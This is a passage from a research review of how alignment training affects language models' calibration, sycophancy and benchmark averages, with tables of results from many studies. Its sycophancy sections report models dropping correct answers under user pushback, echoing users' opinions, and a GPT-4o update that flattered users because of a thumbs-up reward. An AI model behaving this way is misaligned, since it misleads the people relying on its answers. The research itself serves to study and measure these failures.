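| Full original prompt | .709 | .757 |

Most of the improvement came from asking only for a short guess. When the reply began with "Guess:", asking for a probability had almost no effect on the ranking, though it raised the average token confidence from .663 to .732. Two studies could therefore both measure token confidence without asking about confidence and still reach opposite conclusions.

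A likely reason is that an aligned model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence. If it nearly always begins "The capital of France is", the probability that its reply starts with "Paris" is tiny, even if its answer is reliably correct. Token confidence then reflects how the model phrases its answers as well as how likely they are to be right. Asking for a short guess removes much of the variation in phrasing. The same problem could distort a comparison with a base model, since alignment training changes phrasing.

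The original prompt might also have had an unfair advantage because it had produced the answers. Kim and Kang checked this with a second set of answers, produced by the request for a short guess. Token AUROC for these answers was .573 with the bare question, .730 with the original confidence prompt, and .775 with the short-guess request. The context in which a model produced its answers does matter, but the bare question did much worse than the original confidence prompt even though neither had produced these answers.

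Multiple-choice tests are less sensitive to context. When the models saw the options and answered with a letter, changing the context moved the ECE gap by .057 or less for four of the five models, but by up to .343 for Qwen3.5-9B. This makes the early findings from Anthropic and OpenAI more secure, because both used lettered options.

Stated confidence is also a flawed signal, because it can change with the wording of a correct answer. On TriviaQA, Kim and Kang found that the models stated 11.4 points more confidence in a correct answer when it used the dataset's standard name than when it used an accepted alternative. Across all four datasets, the models stated only 5.6 points more confidence in a right answer than in a plausible wrong one generated by another model. On TriviaQA, that difference disappeared when the right answer used the alternative name.

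Kim and Kang compare two signals within aligned models, so their flips don't show whether alignment training improves or harms calibration. When they repeated the test on the base versions, the shift was weaker. The ECE gap moved by .140 on average, and token AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. If context affects aligned models more than base models, the measured effect of training should depend on the context. But this is only a reasonable suspicion, because many base-model replies were unusable and there were small differences in prompt formatting.

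### The probability of saying it and the probability of being right

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) argues that researchers shouldn't expect token probabilities in aligned models to match accuracy. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a model has to predict each toss. The model is right 70% of the time if it always says heads, but only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) if it says heads on a random 70% of tosses and tails on the rest. A model rewarded for accuracy should therefore give "heads" a probability of 1, even though it will be right only 70% of the time.

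On this view, calling such a model miscalibrated is a "category error", because pretraining teaches a model to match how often texts occur, while later training rewards it for giving the best response. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model explicitly for the probability, because "70%" is then the best response and no longer conflicts with accuracy.

The argument explains why reward training makes token probabilities too high. It doesn't follow that they stop being informative, as the RLHF objective described earlier shows. If π₀ is the starting model, the model that maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence is

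π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

Suppose that each question has two possible answers, the starting model is well calibrated, and an answer's average reward equals its chance of being right. Training with β = 0.2 then raises probabilities of 60%, 70% and 90% to 80%, 95% and 99.8%. These are far too high but still in the same order, and a single temperature of 3 brings them back to 61%, 72% and 89%. In this idealized case, training distorts only the scale of the probabilities, much as Kadavath and colleagues found.

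Kim and Kang's results fit this weaker reading of the argument. With the original prompt, token confidence was too high for every model and dataset, yet it ranked answers better than stated confidence did. The results support the proposed remedy less well, since stated confidence had the worse average ECE in all three contexts. Wagner and Abend admit that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, but argue that more training could fix this without changing what the model is asked to do.

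Real reward models may also distort stated confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports one such model's average scores for different ways of wording an answer: 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with a phrase of certainty, and −1.86 for statements with a phrase of doubt. A model trained on such scores would learn to leave out its doubts even when they were justified. The study also found that models still favored confident wording at higher temperatures, so the temperature adjustment that worked for Anthropic's token probabilities wouldn't help someone reading the model's answers.

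### Calibration over meanings

Researchers can avoid the phrasing problem by comparing answers by meaning rather than wording. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped those that meant the same, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Confidence is the share of the 50 answers in the largest group, and the model is scored as correct if that group's answer is correct.

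They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Many aligned models weren't, and they were typically overconfident. This is the strongest evidence here of a real loss of calibration, because it covers many model families and doesn't depend on how a model words its answer.

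Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with a version after SFT and another after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the SFT version was closer to the base model, which suggests that DPO harmed calibration more than SFT did. However, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis by Zhu and colleagues that identified instruction tuning as a main cause of miscalibration. The Mistral comparison covers only one model family, so it can't settle which stage is responsible, and different instruction data may have different effects.

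Nakkiran and colleagues also offer a theory of why base models are calibrated without being trained for it. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the correct next token. If a model puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right 60% of the time, moving some of that probability to other answers would reduce this loss. A well-trained base model should have no such easy improvements left. SFT uses the same loss, so it can preserve calibration, but RLHF, DPO and RLVR aren't guaranteed to.

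In the theory, the model can make the improvement only if it can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. That is plausible when a question asks for a capital city but not when it requires a long calculation. Base models did lose their calibration on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step. They became underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the 50 answers.

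Alignment training could improve calibration if the base model is underconfident. If a base model's most common answer is right 95% of the time but makes up only 70% of its samples, its expected calibration error (ECE) is at least 0.25. Training that raises the share to 90% lowers this minimum to 0.05, though the same increase in confidence would harm a model that was already calibrated. Aligned models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on harder competition problems, so the benefit wouldn't extend to every kind of mathematics.

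Nakkiran and colleagues' results also qualify Wagner and Abend's argument. The probability that a model gives an answer is not the same quantity as the probability that the answer is right, but in base models the two often match. A developer who uses the first to estimate the second gets less accurate estimates when preference tuning separates them.

### Stated and internal confidence

Researchers have recently examined whether overconfident models lack information about their errors or have it but fail to express it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small aligned models state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. On the same questions, probes reach AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), models rated from 0 to 100 whether they could produce a particular word. These ratings predicted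 success no better than chance, but the probability of the token "Yes" predicted it reliably.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found one direction in the activations of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B that tracked how often the model answered a question correctly, and another that tracked the confidence it stated. The cosine similarity between the two stayed below 0.04, so the directions were almost unrelated. Since this was a base model, alignment training can't have caused the separation.

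Miao and Ungar also found that the prompt changed how confidence relates to accuracy in a model's activations. They compared the difference in activations between high and low confidence with the difference between high and low accuracy. The two differences pointed partly the same way when the model only rated its confidence (similarity up to +0.26), but in opposite directions when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in one reply (down to −0.63). Asking for an answer and a confidence rating together, as Tian and colleagues did, may therefore produce worse confidence ratings than the model could otherwise give.

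Miao and Ungar also raised and lowered the stated confidence of aligned models with a vector taken from the corresponding base models. This moved the aligned version of Qwen from an average of 88% down to 39% or up to 99%. They take this as evidence that overconfident aligned models still have the underlying signal. But the vector came from differences in stated confidence, not accuracy, so the result shows only that the aligned model can still express doubt, not that it can do so specifically when its answers are likely to be wrong.

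Training can aim at stated confidence directly. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, studied a reward of

z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the model earns the most on average by stating c = p. When they trained Qwen3-8B this way, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. The model had seldom stated confidence below 0.5 before the training, so it rarely tried low values and had little chance to learn when to use them. It mostly shifted between a few high numbers until the average was about right. A first round of supervised training on a wide range of confidence values improved both metrics.

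*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. It compares a forecasting model's stated probabilities with a probe. The two ranked the forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of .758 for the stated probabilities and .756 for the probe, but the stated probabilities were less well calibrated, with an ECE of .093 compared with .044 for the probe. When the model gave a probability of 93%, it was right 70% of the time.

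Even the difference in scale may come partly from how the two signals are compared. Researchers train a probe on examples labeled right or wrong, so it learns how often each level of internal signal goes with a correct answer, while the stated probabilities get no such correction. A fairer test would first rescale them using the same labeled examples. Since both signals already rank answers equally well, that might remove most of the probe's advantage.

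## How sycophancy is defined and provoked

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it gives up a correct answer because the user objects, repeats a user's political opinion, praises a weak poem because the user wrote it, or assures someone that they behaved well in a quarrel. Alignment training can increase one of these behaviors and leave another unchanged, so a study's conclusion depends on which behavior it tests. It also depends on the wording of the prompts used to provoke that behavior.

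### Several behaviors under one name

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for the middle four behaviors in this table. The first and last come from other studies.

| Behavior | What the user does | What counts as sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Echoing opinions | States a view on a disputed question, then asks for the model's view | Choosing the user's side |
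| Biased feedback | Mentions liking or disliking a text, then asks for comments | Kinder comments on a text the user likes |
| Biased answers | Suggests an answer while asking the question | Lower accuracy when the suggestion is wrong |
| Caving | Objects after the model has answered | Dropping a correct answer |
| Mimicry | Credits a famous poem to the wrong poet | Repeating the mistake without correcting it |
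| Flattery and validation | Describes a personal conflict | Approving of the user's conduct without good reason |

To test whether models abandon their answers when challenged, Sharma and colleagues replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 changed its answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%. Even when the user suggested a wrong answer hesitantly, adding "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by as much as 27%, with Llama 2 affected most.

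Unlike factual questions, opinions have no correct answer to check against, so a model's agreement with one is weak evidence of sycophancy. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) presented Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both sides of each topic. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and disagreed about as often with the reverse, so it seems to have a stable preference for books. On seven other topics, such as cats against dogs and tea against coffee, it usually agreed with whichever side the user took, 93% of the time on average. A test that included only the pro-books statement would have counted the model's agreement with it as sycophantic too.

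### Following a user who is right

A model that changes its answer to match the user's may be correcting a mistake. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the user then suggests a wrong answer to each of those 60 and the right answer to each of the other 40. If the model switches to the user's answer on 10% of the questions it had right and 80% of those it had wrong, it switches 38 times and its accuracy rises from 60% to 86%. A model that never switches stays at 60%, but it scores better if sycophancy is measured by how often a model follows the user.

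The measured rate at which a model follows the user also depends on how many questions it first answers wrong. A base model that makes more mistakes than its aligned version has more chances to accept a correction, so their rates across all questions can differ even if both respond to right and wrong suggestions in the same way. Sharma and colleagues found that, after a user objected, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. But on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the reasoning that models wrote in response to the objection sometimes improved their accuracy.

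Remedies for sycophancy also need to be tested on true statements, because they can reduce agreement with those too. Buchan added a vector to Llama's activations, which cut the model's agreement on the seven two-sided topics by 89% but also made it less willing to agree that the Earth is round.

### The dispute over base models

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography of a user, then asked them for opinions. In one prompt, the user introduces herself as Alice, a researcher in natural language processing, and says she disagrees with the claim that most recent work on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track. She then asks whether the assistant agrees with the claim. The prompt labels the speakers "Human" and "Assistant", and the model picks "Agree" or "Disagree".

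Larger models took the user's side more often. The amount of RLHF hardly mattered, and the result was similar without any. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) cites this as early evidence against the common view that preference tuning causes sycophancy.

The blogger nostalgebraist ran the questions about language research on OpenAI's models, first on a few hundred examples and then more carefully in 2023. The first run gave these rates of agreement with the user, where about 50% means that the user's view made little difference:

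| Model | Training | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| curie | Base model, smaller | 48% |
| davinci | Base model | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | Base model | 57% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | SFT | 53% |
| text-davinci-001 | SFT, including highly rated model outputs | 60% |
| text-davinci-002 | SFT, including highly rated model outputs | 95% |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | 93% |

In the 2023 run, davinci scored 53.7% and a newer base model, davinci-002, scored 53.5%. An OpenAI researcher then reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. OpenAI's base models therefore favored the user's view only slightly and, unlike Anthropic's, didn't become dramatically more sycophantic with size.

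Perez suggested that the metric might explain the disagreement. His team had counted how often the model gave the user's answer the higher probability, while nostalgebraist had averaged the probabilities. The two metrics gave similar results for OpenAI's models. Another reader noticed that Anthropic's prompt ended with "I believe the best answer is". Adding those words moved davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%, far too little to explain the gap.

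A third suggestion was that the baseline, the "zero-step" model, may not have been a plain base model. Anthropic had often used context distillation to make a model behave like a polite assistant before RLHF began. Perez replied that the study had used no context distillation, and the paper calls the zero-step models pretrained.

The disagreement remains unexplained. One possible cause is a difference in the companies' pretraining data. A base model predicts how a conversation is likely to continue, and Perez and colleagues pointed out that online discussions often bring together people with similar views. They also acknowledged trying only one bare prompt. Their result supports a claim about how Anthropic's base models complete that kind of dialogue, but not a general claim that base models are sycophantic.

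Results from OpenAI's tuned models also cast doubt on a simple link between sycophancy and reinforcement learning. The highest-scoring model, text-davinci-002, was trained without reinforcement learning. Its predecessor had the same type of training but scored 35 points lower, so the difference may come from the training data.

### Different trends in the same training run

Perez and colleagues found that RLHF made little difference, but this result also depended on testing for echoed opinions. Sharma and colleagues measured other behaviors in a 52-billion-parameter model from that study as its reinforcement learning progressed. Biased feedback and biased answers increased, while mimicry showed no clear trend. In the separate run that produced Claude 2, biased feedback and mimicry increased. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised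 fine-tuning had probably contributed.

The results also differed by optimization method. Sharma and colleagues drew up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3 and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. Choosing from more responses reduced biased answers and mimicry, but mimicry had risen during reinforcement learning with the same reward model. The two experiments started from different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

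Whether the reward model reduced or increased sycophancy in the selection experiment also depends on the baseline. The responses it selected were less sycophantic than randomly drawn ones. But they were more sycophantic than those the same model selected when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before each dialogue.

The reward model's training data makes these mixed results less surprising. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 human comparisons and found that, other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's beliefs, and also if it was more truthful. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. In a test with 266 common misconceptions, the reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with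 an explanation above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response scored higher 45% of the time.

### When the reward increases agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a condition for the direction of the change. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. As described earlier, ideal RLHF training reweights each response by w = exp(r/β), where r is its reward. The rate of agreement therefore changes by

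Cov(A, w) / E[w],

where both the covariance and the average are over the starting model's responses. If the starting model agrees with probability p, this equals

p(1 − p) · (w₁ − w₀) / E[w],

where w₁ is the average weight of the agreeing responses and w₀ that of the others. Agreement therefore increases if w₁ is larger than w₀ and decreases if it is smaller.

With a large β, which keeps the model close to its starting point, whether training raises or lowers the rate of agreement depends on whether agreeing responses or corrections have the higher average reward. With a small β, a few responses with very high rewards can determine the direction. Suppose that the starting model agrees half the time and that every correction earns a reward of 1. Nine out of ten agreeing responses earn 0 and the tenth earns 3, for an average of 0.3. With β = 2, the rate of agreement falls from 50% to 45%,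 but with β = 0.5, it rises to 85%. The same reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy under light training and increase it under heavy training.

To see how often rewards favor agreement, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers drew several responses from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. A test's overall result can therefore depend on how many prompts of each kind it contains. On their own prompts, a model trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users' false beliefs more often than the SFT model did.

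### Firm answers and strong pushes

Yao and colleagues looked for the origin of sycophancy in 13 open checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These were base and aligned models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. The researchers placed a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured the probability of each letter. A model's lead is

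log p(its own answer) − log p(the suggested answer),

and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

The rate of switching and the size of the push can give opposite answers about alignment training. In this invented example, each question has two options:

| | Base model | Aligned model |
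|---|---|---|
| Lead before the suggestion | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Push | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Lead after the suggestion | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Probability of its own answer, before and after | 73%, 38% | 98%, 73% |

Only the base model changes its answer, but the suggestion pushes the aligned model twice as far. Yao and colleagues found that alignment training multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20, depending on the model family and the dataset. Aligned models therefore switched less often than their base models when the suggestion came before the question, even though it pushed them at least as far. They conclude that a low rate of switching may reflect firmness rather than resistance to the user. Firmness also makes a model slower to accept a correction.

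A larger push does not by itself show that a model gives more weight to what the user says. If training doubled every difference in log-probability, as halving the sampling temperature would, both the leads and the pushes would double, and the model would switch answers on exactly the same questions.

Base models already gave different weight to different speakers, with a professor's claim moving them more than a claim from a stranger described as almost always wrong. Yao and colleagues chose ten such comparisons and checked them in five base–aligned pairs on four datasets. The base and aligned models agreed on the direction of the difference in 196 of 200 cases. But much of the effect came from simply mentioning an option's letter. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim.

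The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. The researchers sorted the questions a model had answered correctly into fifths by the size of the correct answer's lead, then used Sharma and colleagues' "Are you sure?" objection, which suggests no alternative. The three base models they could test mostly kept their answers, and abandoned almost none in the fifth with the largest leads. The released aligned models abandoned more than half in the fifth with the smallest leads and between 6% and 52% in the fifth with the largest. Rescaling the probabilities can't explain this, because the same questions would still have each model's largest leads.

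Naming an alternative answer had a stronger effect. Aligned models followed the suggestion "I think the answer is B" on 12% to 52% of questions when it came before the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came after their answer. Several changed their firmest answers almost as often as their least firm ones. Qwen2.5's aligned version was an exception, and kept its firmest answers more often than its base model did.

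This is good evidence that post-training added caving in these model families, though base models are hard to test in conversation. The OLMo 2 base model had to be left out because it stopped answering with a letter. The evidence doesn't show that preference tuning in particular is responsible. Caving increased at each stage of OLMo 2's training, but in the Tülu 3 family it was highest after SFT, and DPO reduced it.

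Yao and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed because some measured deference to a claim in the prompt and others measured giving in during a conversation. That may explain much of the disagreement, but not the dispute between Perez and nostalgebraist, who asked different companies' base models the same questions and got different results.

### The SycEval audit

SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, also tested whether the timing of an objection affected sycophancy. On mathematics problems, it reported sycophancy in 61.75% of cases when the objection came before the model's answer and 56.52% when it came after. On medical questions, it found no significant difference.

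Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that SycEval's early and late objections differed in content as well as timing. A late objection can say "I think you are wrong are you sure?" An early one has no answer to object to, so it has to name an alternative. Naming an answer is therefore a template confound, a feature of the prompt that varies together with the property the test is meant to isolate. SycEval used four strengths of objection. Only the early version named an answer at the two weakest, but both versions named one at the two strongest.

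To separate timing from naming, Gupta and colleagues added "I think the answer is X" to the late objection. They took 20 samples per question and measured the follow rate, the share of final answers that matched the answer the user was promoting. The original comparison then splits into two parts:

early − late = (late with a name − late) + (early − late with a name).

The first part is the effect of naming an answer, and the second is the effect of timing when both versions name one. The table gives the results in percentage points, and its first column is the sum of the other two, apart from rounding.

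| Model and format | Original comparison | Naming | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +31.4 | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +15.8 | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +34.4 | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +12.4 | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +20.8 | +15.1 | +5.7 |

In the original comparison, early objections look more effective in all five conditions, as SycEval reported for mathematics. When both versions name an answer, early objections look less effective in three of the five. They still look more effective for Qwen3-4B in both formats, although the free-form difference could be due to chance.

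The free-form tests used SycEval's own datasets and all four objection strengths. For Llama, naming an answer raised the follow rate by 49.5 and 47.5 points at the two weakest strengths, where SycEval's late objection names no answer. At the other two strengths, the effect was only 5.9 and 4.3 points and was not statistically significant. One would expect this pattern if naming an answer was responsible for the effect.

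The user in these tests named the correct answer whenever the model had started with a wrong one, so some of the following was an improvement. Here are the multiple-choice results split by whether the model's first answer was right:

| Model and outcome | Late, no name | Late, named | Early, named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B: dropped a right answer | 18.5% | 43.5% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B: corrected a wrong answer | 12.1% | 77.8% | 83.1% |
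| Llama-3.1-8B: dropped a right answer | 29.3% | 59.2% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: corrected a wrong answer | 44.2% | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-4B: dropped a right answer | 2.0% | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-4B: corrected a wrong answer | 13.8% | 42.4% | 79.9% |

Naming made Qwen3-4B follow the user more often, but the whole increase came from accepting corrections. For Llama, counting only dropped right answers reverses the original comparison, even before the naming is matched. Llama dropped right answers less often after early objections (22.7%) than after late ones (29.3%).

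The timing comparison still isn't fully controlled, because the free-form prompts also differ in wording. The early prompt introduces answer X with "I have seen it claimed," while the late prompt presents it as the user's own opinion and adds that the model is wrong. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that who a claim is attributed to can matter. The audit is therefore stronger evidence that SycEval didn't isolate timing than that early objections are less effective.

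Gupta and colleagues don't claim to have separated SycEval's published gap into its parts. They tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whereas SycEval tested commercial models, and the confound affects only half of the objection strengths. A language model graded the free-form answers. On a small sample, it agreed with the majority of four human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

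### Moving the format instruction

The audit's second template confound is the position of the formatting instruction. Gupta and colleagues gave the models made-up arguments for a wrong option. They put the request for a single-letter reply either in the original question or in the later objection. On 36 questions that both models had answered correctly, moving the request from the objection to the question raised caving by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B.

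Neither change is reliable by itself. If all 42 questions that Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly are included, its increase is 14.3 points and no longer statistically significant. For Qwen3-4B's decrease, the paper gives a p-value of 0.017 in one table and 0.10 in another. The two instructions also had slightly different wording. Gupta and colleagues therefore rely on the 26.8-point difference between the models (p = 0.0059). That difference remains statistically significant after correction for their six main hypotheses, but not after correction for all 41 comparisons. A repeat with Qwen3-4B at full numerical precision gave a decrease of 11.1 points, so compressing the model's weights probably didn't cause the effect.

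In the free-form test, moving SycEval's own instruction from the objection to the question, with its wording unchanged, reduced caving by 5.1 points in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-4B, caving changed by 0.7 points, which an equivalence test found to be practically zero. This is better evidence that the instruction's position can matter for one model and not another, but it doesn't reproduce the reversal. Llama caved less mostly because it kept more of its correct answers. It abandoned 54.7% of them when the instruction was in the objection and 42.8% when it was in the question.

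The audit tested only aligned models, so its results don't show what alignment training did, though a base model and its aligned version might differ in the same way. The audit ends with three checks for benchmark designers.

### Emotional framing and human judges

In social situations, the way a user describes a problem can matter as much as the problem itself. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave nine open models the same situations in eight versions, including a neutral one, one that asked for reassurance and one that asked for independent judgment. Some situations came from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a model as sycophantic if it sided with the writer, but they acknowledge that a model might do so out of independent moral judgment.

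In a check on a subset of the data, asking for reassurance raised the sycophancy rate on the Reddit posts by 15.3 points, and asking for independent judgment lowered it by 4.2. On statements that contained an unsupported assumption, asking for reassurance raised the rate by 22.4 points, and asking for independent judgment lowered it by 19.6. Emotional wording had little effect on those statements, lowering the rate by 0.8 points with the original sentence and raising it by an average of 1.4 with two paraphrases.

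A third set of situations called for open-ended advice, and a GPT-4-based judge labeled each response as sycophantic or not. Huang and colleagues compared the judge's labels with human labels on a sample of 500 responses and found 86.4% agreement after excluding unclear cases. Most disagreements involved responses that expressed sympathy without clearly endorsing the user's view, or that endorsed it and then added a qualification. Alignment training often makes models warmer, so a judge that labels warmth as approval would overstate their sycophancy.

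### An update that users liked

Users' own ratings can have the opposite problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that many users found embarrassingly flattering. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary of the company's account, OpenAI's offline tests hadn't caught the flattery. Human testers had been asked to look at tone and style but not specifically at sycophancy, and some said the model seemed slightly "off". But users reacted positively in trials comparing the new version with the old one, so OpenAI released it. A few days later, the company went back to an earlier version.

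OpenAI blamed a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other rewards that limited sycophancy. The trials then measured whether users liked the responses, which was close to what the new reward had encouraged. The update scored better than the previous version on that measure but would have scored worse on a test for flattery.

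## Which tasks the comparison covers

A study that averages over many tasks combines gains and losses into one number, and the sign of that number can depend on which tasks the researchers chose. If the aligned model differs from the baseline by D₁ on the first task, D₂ on the second and so on, the average difference is

w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + …,

where the weights w add up to 1. Suppose alignment training adds 10 points on tests of following instructions and costs 5 points on tests of arithmetic. One test of each kind gives an average gain of 2.5 points, but one instruction test and three arithmetic tests give an average loss of 1.25.

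Both averages can be correct, so a reversal of this kind usually means that the effect really depends on conditions. The average is useful only to someone whose own mix of tasks resembles the weighting used to compute it.

### Turning alignment up and down

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, built models whose degree of preference tuning a user can adjust. They trained base models with SFT, then used DPO to train one added layer. For each token, the model mixes two sets of scores, one computed without the added layer and one with it:

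(1 − λ) · h_SFT + λ · h_DPO.

The model is the SFT model at λ = 0 and the DPO model at λ = 1. At λ = 2 it is twice as far from the SFT model as the DPO model is. Because the starting point is the SFT model rather than the pretrained base model, the experiment measures only the effect of preference tuning. The table gives scores in percent. CMMLU is a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

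| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: λ = 0, 1, 2 | Qwen2.5-7B: λ = 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.8, 59.9, 60.0 | 71.4, 70.4, 69.3 |
| CMMLU | 47.6, 47.9, 48.0 | 81.8, 81.3, 80.5 |
| GSM8K | 57.0, 60.7, 54.7 | 82.2, 72.7, 65.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 54.3, 56.9, 61.1 | 56.4, 58.4, 61.1 |
| Average | 54.7, 56.3, 56.0 | 73.0, 70.7, 69.1 |

Between λ = 0 and λ = 2, Llama's average rises by 1.3 points, but without TruthfulQA it falls by 0.5. Qwen's average falls with or without TruthfulQA. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning declines slightly as alignment gets stronger, which doesn't describe either model well. Llama's GSM8K score rises at first and drops below its starting point only at λ = 2, by an amount that chance could explain. Qwen's score falls by 16.7 points, a large drop, though some of it could come from answers the extractor missed.

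The sign of the effect can also change within a single benchmark. Each MT-Bench conversation has two questions in a row, and a language model grades each reply. As λ rose from 0 to 2, Qwen's grade for the first reply rose from 7.43 to 8.51, while its grade for the second fell from 7.01 to 5.58. The average grade was higher than the SFT model's at λ = 1 and lower at λ = 2. In one conversation, Qwen was given a puzzle about parked cars and was then asked for the car colors in order. It ignored the puzzle and listed popular car colors.

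Zhu and colleagues call this an alignment tax and blame the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. But when they trained the whole model with DPO on the same data, its second reply scored 7.80, well above the SFT model's. The loss therefore seems to come from training only the added layer on single-turn data, not from preference tuning in general.

### Predicting people in repeated games

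A much larger study, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a reversal in which kind of model, base or aligned, better predicts human decisions. It compares 120 pairs of base and aligned models on 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. Both models in each pair come from the same developer. The last column counts the pairs in which each kind of model predicted people's decisions better.

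| Game | What the person decides | Decisions | Base wins, aligned wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a proposed split of money | 1,788 | 75, 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy from a seller who may be lying | 3,180 | 32, 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price | 1,182 | 25, 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | Which of two moves to make | 3,900 | 81, 13 |

The matrix games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate with or betray the other, and the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players with different preferences try to coordinate. In all the games, people played against language models without knowing this for certain.

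For each decision, the model read the rules, the history of the game and the start of a JSON reply that broke off just before the decision. Shapira and colleagues then read the probabilities of the possible next words. In bargaining, for example, the predicted chance of acceptance was

p = P(accept) / [ P(accept) + P(reject) ].

Each model's score was the correlation between p and the actual decisions, coded as 1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison, and base models won 213 of 235 comparisons.

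Win counts don't show how large the differences were. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In the matrix games, the corresponding gaps were only 0.04 and 0.11.

Another weakness of the correlation is that it can fall when a model pushes moderate probabilities toward 0 or 1, even if the model still ranks the decisions correctly. Preference tuning often pushes probabilities this way, which could exaggerate the aligned models' deficit. But that effect can't easily explain correlations near zero. In bargaining, for example, Llama-3.1-8B's correlation was 0.45 as a base model and −0.03 after alignment.

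### The crossed format control

In the main comparison, Shapira and colleagues tested each model in its native format. They also tested each kind of model in the other's format, in case the aligned models had lost because of the chat template.

| Prompt format | Base wins per aligned win |
|---|---|
| Native format for each model | 9.7 |
| Plain text for both | 5.0 |
| Aligned model's chat template for both | 5.3 |

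This rules out different input text as the only reason base models won. The last row is especially convincing because the base models had no training with those templates. The format may still account for part of the gap, since the base models' share of wins falls from 91% to about 83%. The change in weights could come from any stage after pretraining, as in other comparisons of released pairs.

The wording of the request didn't matter much either. Across the original prompt and nine variations, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. One variation told the model to predict what a participant had decided. An aligned model might otherwise answer as if it were playing the game itself, but base models won 105 to 3 even with this instruction.

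However, every successful prompt ended with the unfinished JSON reply. When the researchers tried looser endings, such as "Answer:", the base models' probability on the decision words fell from about 90% to below 10%, too little for a reliable prediction. The test also uses only a single token, so it can't show how well an aligned model would predict people if it could reason first.

### What the filters removed

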